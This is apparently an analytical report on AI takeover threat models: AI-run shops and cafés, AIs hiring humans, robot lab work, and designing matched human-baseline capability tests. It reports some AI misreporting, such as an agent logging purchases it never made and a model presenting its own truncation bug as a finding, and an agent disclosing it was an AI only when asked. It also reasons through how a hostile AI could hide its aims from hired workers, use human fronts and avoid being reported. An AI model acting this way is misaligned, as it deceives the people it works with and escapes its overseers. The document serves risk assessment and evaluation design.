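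In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a corporate card to open a shop in San Francisco. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes what happened. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff by telephone. It offered some applicants a job after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, and it sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot it, and recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to look the policy up. By August the shop had not made a profit.

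In April 2026, a café managed by Mona, an AI agent that uses Google's Gemini, opened in Stockholm with a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café took $5,700 in sales in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

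Most of these mistakes came from poor memory, not from lacking a body. An Andon Labs employee said Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fit in its context window. But the mistakes were harder for Mona to notice because it wasn't in the kitchen, where anyone would have seen the pile of gloves and the missing stove.

Andon Labs also provided the legal personality. It signed the San Francisco lease and formally employs the staff there, and its own people reviewed and carried out the dismissal. According to The Washington Times (2026), it would be unclear who was legally responsible if a customer at the café got food poisoning. An AI acting against its developer's wishes would have to find another person or company to sign on its behalf.

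These businesses are poor evidence of a ceiling on what AI can do without a body. Better models have come out since, and the office shop went from losses to profit within months. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubts humans could run the vending business much better, though he has a company to promote. He adds that the shop and the café are messier than vending. No one has compared Luna or Mona with a good human manager who had the same money and worked only by phone and camera.

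### What an AI loses by hiring people

An employer who can't visit has to put everything into words. Mona, unlike the baristas, didn't know there was no stove. In an ordinary business, such gaps in knowledge do little damage because the staff know what the business is for and correct the instructions. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

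A hostile AI would find such corrections harder to get. Workers who know the purpose of a job can fix mistakes in their instructions, but they can also refuse the job or report it. Hiding the purpose makes them less likely to object, but they will then follow a wrong instruction without noticing. The better the AI hides its aim, the more exact its instructions must be, and the experiments so far suggest that AIs are weak at giving exact instructions about places they can't see.

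Checking the work is also difficult. An AI can ask for a photograph, but a photograph may show the wrong room or last week's work, and the AI may misread it. An AI can also lose track of what it has done itself. In a trial with Fortune's staff, an Andon Labs agent handling dozens of requests at once recorded purchases it hadn't made, according to Lichtenberg.

A worker can also take the money and do nothing. An ordinary employer could sue or warn others, but a hiding AI can do neither without attracting attention. Paying after delivery protects the AI, but then the worker has to trust a stranger with no address to pay.

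Suppose that a hired person understands the job with probability 0.9, does it honestly with probability 0.9, and keeps quiet about it with probability 0.95. The chance that all three go well is about 77%, close to the 80% that the earlier five-step example assumed for a delegated step. These numbers are invented, and the last one matters most in a large operation. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of reporting what they were asked to do, the chance that nobody does is

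(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person's chance of reporting, *q*, is 5%, the chance that nobody reports is 95% with one person, 36% with twenty and 8% with fifty. Dividing the work into smaller pieces makes each piece look more innocent but involves more people. If twenty jobs become eighty, each person's chance of reporting has to fall from 5% to about 1.3% to keep the overall odds the same.

A single report to the police may also achieve nothing, because they receive plenty of odd complaints and a worker may have little to tell them beyond an email address. Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that if human allies buy the land and rent the servers, the property will officially be theirs, so the authorities could find it very hard to tell what is going on. This arrangement is more plausible with a few committed allies than with a large hired workforce.

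### Robots and automated laboratories

A robot won't report the person using it, but few robots can yet do a laboratory worker's job. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that carrying out an experiment at the bench "still requires a human operator". Most robot-control models learn from demonstrations in homes and on tabletops, where they rarely encounter pipettes, centrifuges or transparent liquids. Recording demonstrations in real laboratories is expensive, so Ren and colleagues generated them in simulation, using 10,000 virtual laboratories. Their model, LabVLA, had the highest average success rate of those they compared, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The comparison was done in simulation, so it doesn't show how the model would handle real glassware.

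In *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a real robot arm by writing its own programs, with no demonstrations to copy. After each step, it recorded what it believed had happened, then checked this against a balance, a camera or another instrument. It saved useful programs for later runs. For comparison, Xu and colleagues repeated one version of each task without any saved programs. The times below, in minutes, include Claude's reasoning and programming as well as the arm's movement.

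| Task | First run | Last run | Without saved programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water to a target weight | 21 | 9 | 23 |
| Heat a beaker of water and reweigh it | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Split water between two dishes | 48 | 22 | 79 |
| Calibrate two conductivity cells | 20 | 15 | Stopped after it cracked one |

The AI took nine minutes to pour 25 grams of water to within a gram, which a person could probably do in one. The arm moved for only about two and a half minutes, and the AI spent most of the rest thinking and writing code. It did learn from its mistakes. None of its first three attempts to split the water between two dishes got both amounts right. In the third, it noticed that about 0.8 grams arrived after it had stopped pouring, so it stopped early from then on, and both later attempts succeeded.

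The fifth task combined the others into a workflow of nearly four hours, in which the AI mixed, heated and measured a gel that conducts electricity. It met all eight of the researchers' criteria, and the model fees were about $36. Its two gels had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, and one that the researchers made by hand from the same recipe measured 0.71. All three were within the published range for such gels. The comparison is very small, with only one handmade gel, but it suggests that a robot can produce an ordinary result even if it works slowly.

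Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, on one bench, with a person standing by to refill containers and change cables. The five tasks cover 55% to 63% of the kinds of operation in three collections of laboratory procedures, but these percentages don't account for difficulty. Pouring water into a dish with a half-gram tolerance is much easier than pipetting a tiny volume accurately.

The hot plate had no connection to a computer, so the arm turned its knob while a camera read the display. Petersson joked to Fortune that there is no programming interface for a coffee maker. An AI with a capable arm wouldn't need one, and could use many machines built for human hands, including those outside laboratories.

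An AI can send instructions to an automated laboratory, where robots already do many operations, but the instructions are often unusable. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents sent 607 procedures to an automated chemistry laboratory, and experts judged only 24.9% of them executable. The chance of failure also grows with each operation. A procedure with 20 operations succeeds 82% of the time if each operation works 99% of the time, and 36% if each works 95% of the time. The laboratory's owner can also record every order and refuse suspicious ones.

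An AI could also use machinery that is already online, such as delivery robots or military drones, if it hacked them or their owners gave it control. It would not have to explain anything to a worker or trust one. But a delivery robot can't do much except deliver things, and somebody on site can usually switch a machine off.

### What scientists say about AI at the bench

For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists, in their laboratories and field sites where possible. The scientists gave three reasons for not relying on AI in physical tasks. Some of their work, such as surgery to implant sensors in rodents' brains, is too delicate to risk a mistake. Some of it happens in places where AI tools are hard to reach, such as clean rooms. They also felt that AI couldn't match their tacit knowledge. In nuclear fusion, for instance, people judge partly by feel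 whether they are handling a tiny fuel capsule correctly.

These reasons have different implications for a threat model. A clean room makes it hard for a person to consult a chatbot, but it wouldn't hinder an AI with its own robot inside. A scientist who might lose months of work has good reason to avoid errors that an attacker with spare materials could accept. Only the third reason is about whether AI matches an expert, and it is the scientists' opinion, formed mostly by using chatbots. Some also kept AI at a distance because they wanted to do the work themselves. The assistants the scientists imagined would monitor experiments, keep the laboratory's records in order and do chores.

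Like Active Site's laboratory trial, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) measured uplift. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a robot dog to perform the same tasks. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1 and the other only the internet. The team with Claude got more done, and did it faster. AI helped them more clearly than it helped the beginners in Active Site's trial, perhaps because controlling a robot is largely programming.

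### Which steps still need a body

An AI can steal files, find flaws in software and persuade people by text without a body. But unless the law changes, it can't take an oath of office or own land in its own name, even with a robot body. Few plans for seizing power strictly require the AI to do either, because a human front can hold the office or the land.

Surviving without people is the step that lacking a body blocks most firmly today. Shulman told Patel that even an AI in full control of its servers would be vulnerable to people physically destroying them until it had infrastructure that didn't depend on humans or had gained control of society. People also run power stations and replace failed chips. No robot of late 2026 could take over all that work, so an AI that killed or drove away its human helpers would soon stop running. This is a reason to doubt scenarios in which an AI strikes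 early, though not ones in which it threatens people or keeps some of them on its side.

Between these extremes, lacking a body mostly makes an AI slower and its activities harder to hide. An AI can pay someone a small fee to move a parcel across a city. Skilled laboratory work is much harder to buy, because few people can do it and those who can are likely to recognise a dangerous request. Anything on an industrial scale needs so many workers and deliveries that outsiders would probably notice it, unless it looked like a normal business.

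More robots would make it easier for an AI to move things and to survive without people. In Shulman's slower scenario, an AI secretly takes control of its own computers, then waits while people build robot factories and automated armies, partly because they fear falling behind rival countries. The takeover could then consist of the army disobeying an order. Since the AI would not have hired anyone, nobody could have reported it.

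How soon this could happen depends partly on how easily skills transfer between robots. People each have to practise pipetting, but a robot's program can be copied, so if a program that works on one arm also worked on thousands of others, physical skill could spread as fast as software. Xu and colleagues leave moving their AI's saved programs to other benches and laboratories for future work. Until someone shows that such transfers work, a threat model should name who or what would carry out each physical step.

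## Tests that could confirm or refute the floor

If a threat model specifies who or what would carry out each step, researchers can test whether a particular AI does that step at least as well as the best human practitioners. A fair test requires a matched baseline, meaning human results on the same task with comparable time, tools, information and incentives. Researchers also need to choose the right people for the comparison and write down beforehand a rule for deciding that the floor has failed.

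### An outcome the AI could fail to reach

The claim being tested should be specific enough to refute, such as "Over 50 negotiations, the AI gets its client at least as good a price as a champion negotiator does" rather than "The AI negotiates well." The test should measure the outcome the threat model depends on. If a plan needs a working machine, testers should switch the machine on rather than ask a panel whether the design reads well.

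The task also has to be hard enough to reveal any gap between the best people and the AI. In Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy video game, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the base difficulty, which leaves a champion almost no room to do better. Someone who tested only that difficulty would have concluded that AI matches the champions. At the hardest difficulty, however, Astra wins 17% of runs and the top human players win an estimated 85%, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

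The game is nearly ten years old, so models have trained on a great deal of writing about it. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, therefore also tested models on the game's 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, while top players win about 95%.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs that nearly half of 60 widely used tests have become too easy. It also describes a partial remedy, in which an AI judge compares how two models solved questions that both got right. These comparisons predicted the models' ability on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of predictions based on scores alone. But the method is unreliable when a new kind of model appears. For example, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length.

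### Recruiting the best people

Finding people skilled enough for these tests is also becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Comparing AI with those people can no longer show whether the floor holds, because an AI that beats them could still be well below the best practitioners.

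Suppose that testers draw *n* practitioners at random from a profession. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the top 1% is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The table also gives the chance of including someone from the top 0.1%, which is closer to what threat modelers usually mean by "the best".

| People drawn at random | At least one from the top 1% | At least one from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
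| 24 | 21% | 2% |
| 56 | 43% | 5% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% |
| 2,995 | Almost certain | 95% |

Ten professionals competed with ARTEMIS, the persuasion experiments included 56 elite debaters, and TasteVal, a recent test of research ability, included 24 experts. The researchers looked for people with strong records rather than drawing at random, so their chances of including a top practitioner were better than the table suggests, but nobody knows by how much.

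A tournament can find exceptional people far more efficiently than random recruitment. Suppose 1,000 people enter, ten of whom are in the top 1% for skill. Scores on a short screening task depend equally on skill and luck, and the organisers keep the 100 people with the best scores. On average, about eight of the ten will get through, whereas a random draw of 100 entrants would include only one.

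The organisers should then set a new task and compare the AI only with people's results on it. The screening scores include the good luck that helped people qualify, so they would overstate the humans' skill.

Unlike a flat fee, prizes attract people who expect to do well and give them a reason to keep trying after the first hour. Track records are a better guide to skill in chess, where luck matters little over many games, than in politics or business.

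### Matching time, tools, incentives and attempts

Few published comparisons give enough detail for readers to judge whether the conditions were fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human result for comparison, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human participants.

Time is difficult to match because an AI can read a book in seconds, so equal hours let it do far more work than an expert. Equal spending can favour the AI even more. In TasteVal, an attempt cost $282 on average for the best model and $9,123 for an expert, so the cost of one expert attempt would have paid for about 32 attempts by the model. A threat model should use the limit that a real attacker would face, which may be a deadline for some steps and a budget for others.

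The number of attempts allowed can affect a test's result more than anything else. If a failure in the real task would do little harm to the plan and somebody can recognise the best result, testers can let the AI make several attempts and count the best. If one failure would end the plan, they should count only the first. The same rule should apply to the human.

Testers need to take the same care with tools and information. A hacker who normally uses her own software will do worse on a borrowed laptop, and an AI without internet access may fail at something it could have looked up. Most experts now use AI, so testers have to say whether they banned it. Banning the experts from using AI makes sense when testing the floor, because the floor compares an AI with human skill. A forecast of how the AI would fare against real defenders should assume they have their usual tools, including any AI.

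The people and the model also both have to perform at their best. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, notes that badly motivated or poorly equipped people produce a low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The model looks less dangerous than it is when testers give it poor instructions or weak supporting software, or leave its refusals switched on. STREAM therefore asks developers to report the model's tools, its limits on time and text, any refusals and any attempts to get round its safeguards. For the people, it asks for their number, qualifications, time, resources and pay, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Much of its advice on people comes from 2025 work on rigorous human baselines by Wei and colleagues, who recommend calculating beforehand how many participants a comparison needs.

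STREAM has 28 criteria, each worth up to one point, and most would also suit hacking tests. The score measures only how fully a developer described a test, so a poor test can still get a perfect score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The developers reported many details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

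### Separating missing skill from missing hands

When an AI directs a physical task and it fails, the AI may have given bad instructions, or the person following them may have lacked the skill to carry out good ones. To distinguish these causes, testers can use a crossed design in which an AI and a top expert each direct both a beginner and a skilled worker.

One harmless test task is repairing a broken pendulum clock so that it gains or loses less than a minute a week. The expert, a champion clockmaker, and the AI each direct a person at the bench only by exchanging text and photographs. The table shows invented success rates for the champion and for three possible AIs.

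| Director | Beginner's hands | Skilled hands |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 40% |
| Champion clockmaker | 30% | 85% |
| AI "A" | 30% | 85% |
| AI "B" | 12% | 50% |
| AI "C" | 10% | 85% |

Moving down a column changes the skill (*s* in the earlier formula) but not the hands, which are part of the endowments (*e*). Moving along a row changes the hands but not the skill.

A matches the champion in both columns, so it has the skill and needs only a skilled repairer to raise its success rate from 30% to 85%. B lacks the skill, because it adds only 10 points to what a skilled repairer manages alone, and even with his help it would be 35 points behind the champion. C knows as much about clocks as the champion but can't guide a beginner. Perhaps it uses terms that only a specialist understands, or doesn't notice what the beginner forgot to mention.

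A test that used only beginners would give B and C almost the same score, although C is much more capable if it can find skilled help. A's 30% success rate would also look poor, even though the champion does no better when working through a beginner. The Active Site trial had this limitation because it used only beginners, with no expert directing them.

The top row matters because a skilled repairer also brings their own knowledge. Without that row, testers might credit B with all of its 50%. Testers should also have the champion repair some clocks herself. If she succeeds 95% of the time, she loses 10 percentage points by working through a skilled repairer and 65 by working through a beginner. These differences show how much an AI would gain from having its own hands, if they were as good as hers.

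Such an experiment needs many clocks. With 20 for each combination, the gap between the champion's 30% and B's 12% would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100 each, the margin would be about 11 points.

Researchers have already run simpler experiments that change one factor at a time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of their own working time to make the same piece of software run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because the task and the hours were the same, the difference in models probably explains the gap. The pilot had no expert in the AI's role, so it did not test the floor.

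*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should pay more attention to people and AI working as a team. It suggests quick tests of the AI alone, then tests with simulated partners, and tests with real people for systems close to release. It also argues that tests for dangerous abilities are in essence team tests, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger. This is often right for misuse, where a person wants help. But an AI can also do better without its partner, as the models did in Zhang and colleagues' biology study, so a threat model needs results for the AI alone and for the team.

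### Separating the message from the messenger

The same method works for persuasion, but the factor being tested is the speaker's standing with listeners rather than the use of hands. Testers try an AI persuader and a human persuader under two conditions. In one, listeners are told truthfully who is talking, and in the other they're told nothing. The invented figures below show how far each persuader moves opinions on a 100-point scale.

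| Persuader | No label | Truthful label |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12 | 9 |
| Human | 8 | 9 |

The AI leads by 4 points without labels, but labels lower the AI's result by 3 points and raise the human's by 1, so the two tie. An AI with these results would write better messages but lose its advantage once people knew an AI had written them. In the real experiments described earlier, labels made less difference than this.

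Listeners may realise they are talking to an AI even without a label, as nearly everyone did in one of those experiments, so testers have to ask them who they thought was talking. Testers also have to limit length and speed if they want to measure the quality of the messages rather than their quantity.

The "human" in this design is still a stranger to the participants, so testers would need another group to measure what a politician's reputation adds. In that group, the politician would speak under her own name to people who have heard of her.

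### Deciding the verdict beforehand

After seeing the results, someone who believes in the floor can always blame a failure on poor instructions, and a sceptic can dismiss a success as unrepresentative. Testers can prevent much of this if they publish their rule for judging the results before the test, or give it to an outside body by then.

Suppose a champion succeeds at a task 80% of the time. No experiment can show that an AI is exactly as good, so the testers decide how large a shortfall they can ignore in the threat model, here 10 percentage points.

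| 95% range for the AI's success rate minus the champion's | Verdict for this task |
|---|---|
| Entirely above −10 points | Supports the floor |
| Entirely below −10 points | Counts against the floor |
| Includes −10 points | Undecided |

With 20 attempts each, the range would extend about 25 points either way, and the verdict would nearly always be "undecided". If the AI truly equals the champion, each would need to make about 250 attempts for an 80% chance of a clear verdict. No champion will do a week-long task 250 times, so long tasks need either scores that capture partial success or several champions whose results the testers can pool.

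A low score on an easy task can show that an AI lacks expert ability. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer announces beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert ability at laboratory troubleshooting, while a higher score would only call for more tests. Comparing an AI with ordinary professionals works the same way, since an AI that can't match them can't match the best ones either.

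### TasteVal: the same hands for everyone

TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), comes closer to this standard than most published comparisons. It measures how well a model or a person chooses experiments in AI research, such as deciding which data to train a model on. The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes and runs the programs. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether its Researcher is human. TasteVal therefore fills one complete column of the crossed design, in which an AI and an expert each direct the same Coder.

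Both sides had 40 hours of computing on a single chip, to be used within 120 hours of real time. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about their subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt at each became the baseline.

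The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach a given score, compared with the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide because results varied greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but the figure was almost the same when only the other seven were scored.

The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because it sets the best human attempt against the model's average over six attempts. If three equally skilled people try a task, the best score will typically be about 0.85 standard deviations above their average through luck alone. But 24 people over eight tasks is only three per task, and three people drawn at random would include someone from the top 1% just 3% of the time. These experts were a much better group than a random draw. The result shows that Opus 5.5 beats strong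 specialists, but the best researcher in each field might still have beaten it.

Giving the programming to a Coder could have held the models back, because they couldn't see the code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do its own programming too. It scored 0.84 with the Coder and 0.80 alone, so using a Coder made no clear difference.

The clear scoring may have mattered more. Researchers could have any attempt scored quickly and accurately, which is rare in real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the baseline to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so we don't know how much their efficiency would have fallen. The transcripts suggest that the experts might have coped better, because the strongest of them began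 by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in five areas including graphic design and research planning. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Staff then graded the results against the requirements they apply to one another's work.

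Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that every one of those tasks would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

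*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

This is fairly strong evidence against the floor for this kind of work, because a competent employee is easier to match than the best researcher in the field. But the comparison isn't evenly matched, because employees can normally ask a colleague a question and revise a draft, while the models had to get everything right the first time. Epoch AI had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually passed it, so the finding that AI met the standard on none of the remaining tasks is partly a result of that choice.

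TasteVal found a model better than experts at choosing experiments, while Epoch AI's test found models poor at designing informative ones. These findings can both be right because the tasks differed. TasteVal gave its Researchers a fixed problem and a number to improve, but Epoch AI's models had to decide for themselves what was worth knowing and whether they had found it. A threat modeler should ask which task a given step resembles. Getting a program to run on a target machine is closer to TasteVal's task, and deciding which of a hundred stolen documents matters is closer to Epoch AI's.

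### Stand-ins for what nobody can test

No one can ethically let an AI try to win real power or cause mass harm to see whether it succeeds, so researchers have to use harmless stand-ins, such as a simulated company network, a laboratory exercise with safe materials, or a mock legislature whose members trade votes over a small sum of real money. Researchers can use these stand-ins to measure skill under good conditions and can repeat them hundreds of times.

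Stand-ins for a real task usually leave out whatever makes it dangerous to attempt, such as the risk that someone will call the police. Players in a mock legislature have no careers to lose, so they may accept deals that a senator would refuse. These omissions make the task easier, but restrictions such as rules against deceiving bystanders make it harder by removing methods that a hostile AI would use. An AI may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

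Testers can check a stand-in by giving it to people whose ability they already know. If experienced diplomats do no better than students in a negotiation game, the game probably doesn't measure what makes diplomats effective, and an AI's victory in it is weak evidence of diplomatic skill. The text chats in which professional canvassers did no better than amateurs may have failed this check.

Testers can also divide a dangerous plan into steps and test each one harmlessly. This shows where an AI is weak, but multiplying the success rates can overestimate or underestimate its chance of completing the whole plan. Suppose an AI has the same chances as the human expert in the earlier example, 90% at each of five steps and 59% overall. Testers usually start each step from a correct result they supply, whereas in a real attempt the AI would start from its own earlier work. If one in five apparently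 successful attempts contained a hidden flaw from an earlier step, the overall figure would fall to 47%. Without hidden flaws, an AI that noticed its failures and could retry each step once, with the same chance of success, would finish 95% of the time. Testers should therefore also run a harmless task from beginning to end, with as many steps and handovers as the real plan.

### From test results to a threat model

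A modeler who uses the floor assumes that the AI does at least as well as the best human at every step. With test results, the modeler can instead estimate a range for the AI's success rate at each step. The modeler starts from the margin of error in the most closely matched test and widens it for each way the test differs from the real step. An untested step gets a wide range rather than the expert's success rate by default.

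In this invented example, a modeler gives a range for the success rate of each step in a three-step plan. Each range below is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true rate.

| Step | Closest evidence | Range for the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the software | Matched test against champions | 60–90% |
| Persuading a partner | Matched test, but with strangers in text | 30–60% |
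| Getting the physical work done | A few small trials | 5–40% |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.9%, and multiplying the highest gives 22%. That is the right range only if the modeler's errors all run in the same direction, for instance because a more capable AI would be better at everything. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the range is about 1.4% to 13%.

Almost 90% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the third step, the physical work, so the next test should be on that step. Another experiment on software would barely narrow the estimate. Replacing the first range with the floor would change the estimate little. Assuming that the AI also matches the best human at the physical work would raise it a great deal, but only a few small trials support that assumption.

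Each range should also record its date, the model tested, and the software around the model. On TasteVal, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about four, so modelers should retest whatever is changing fastest.
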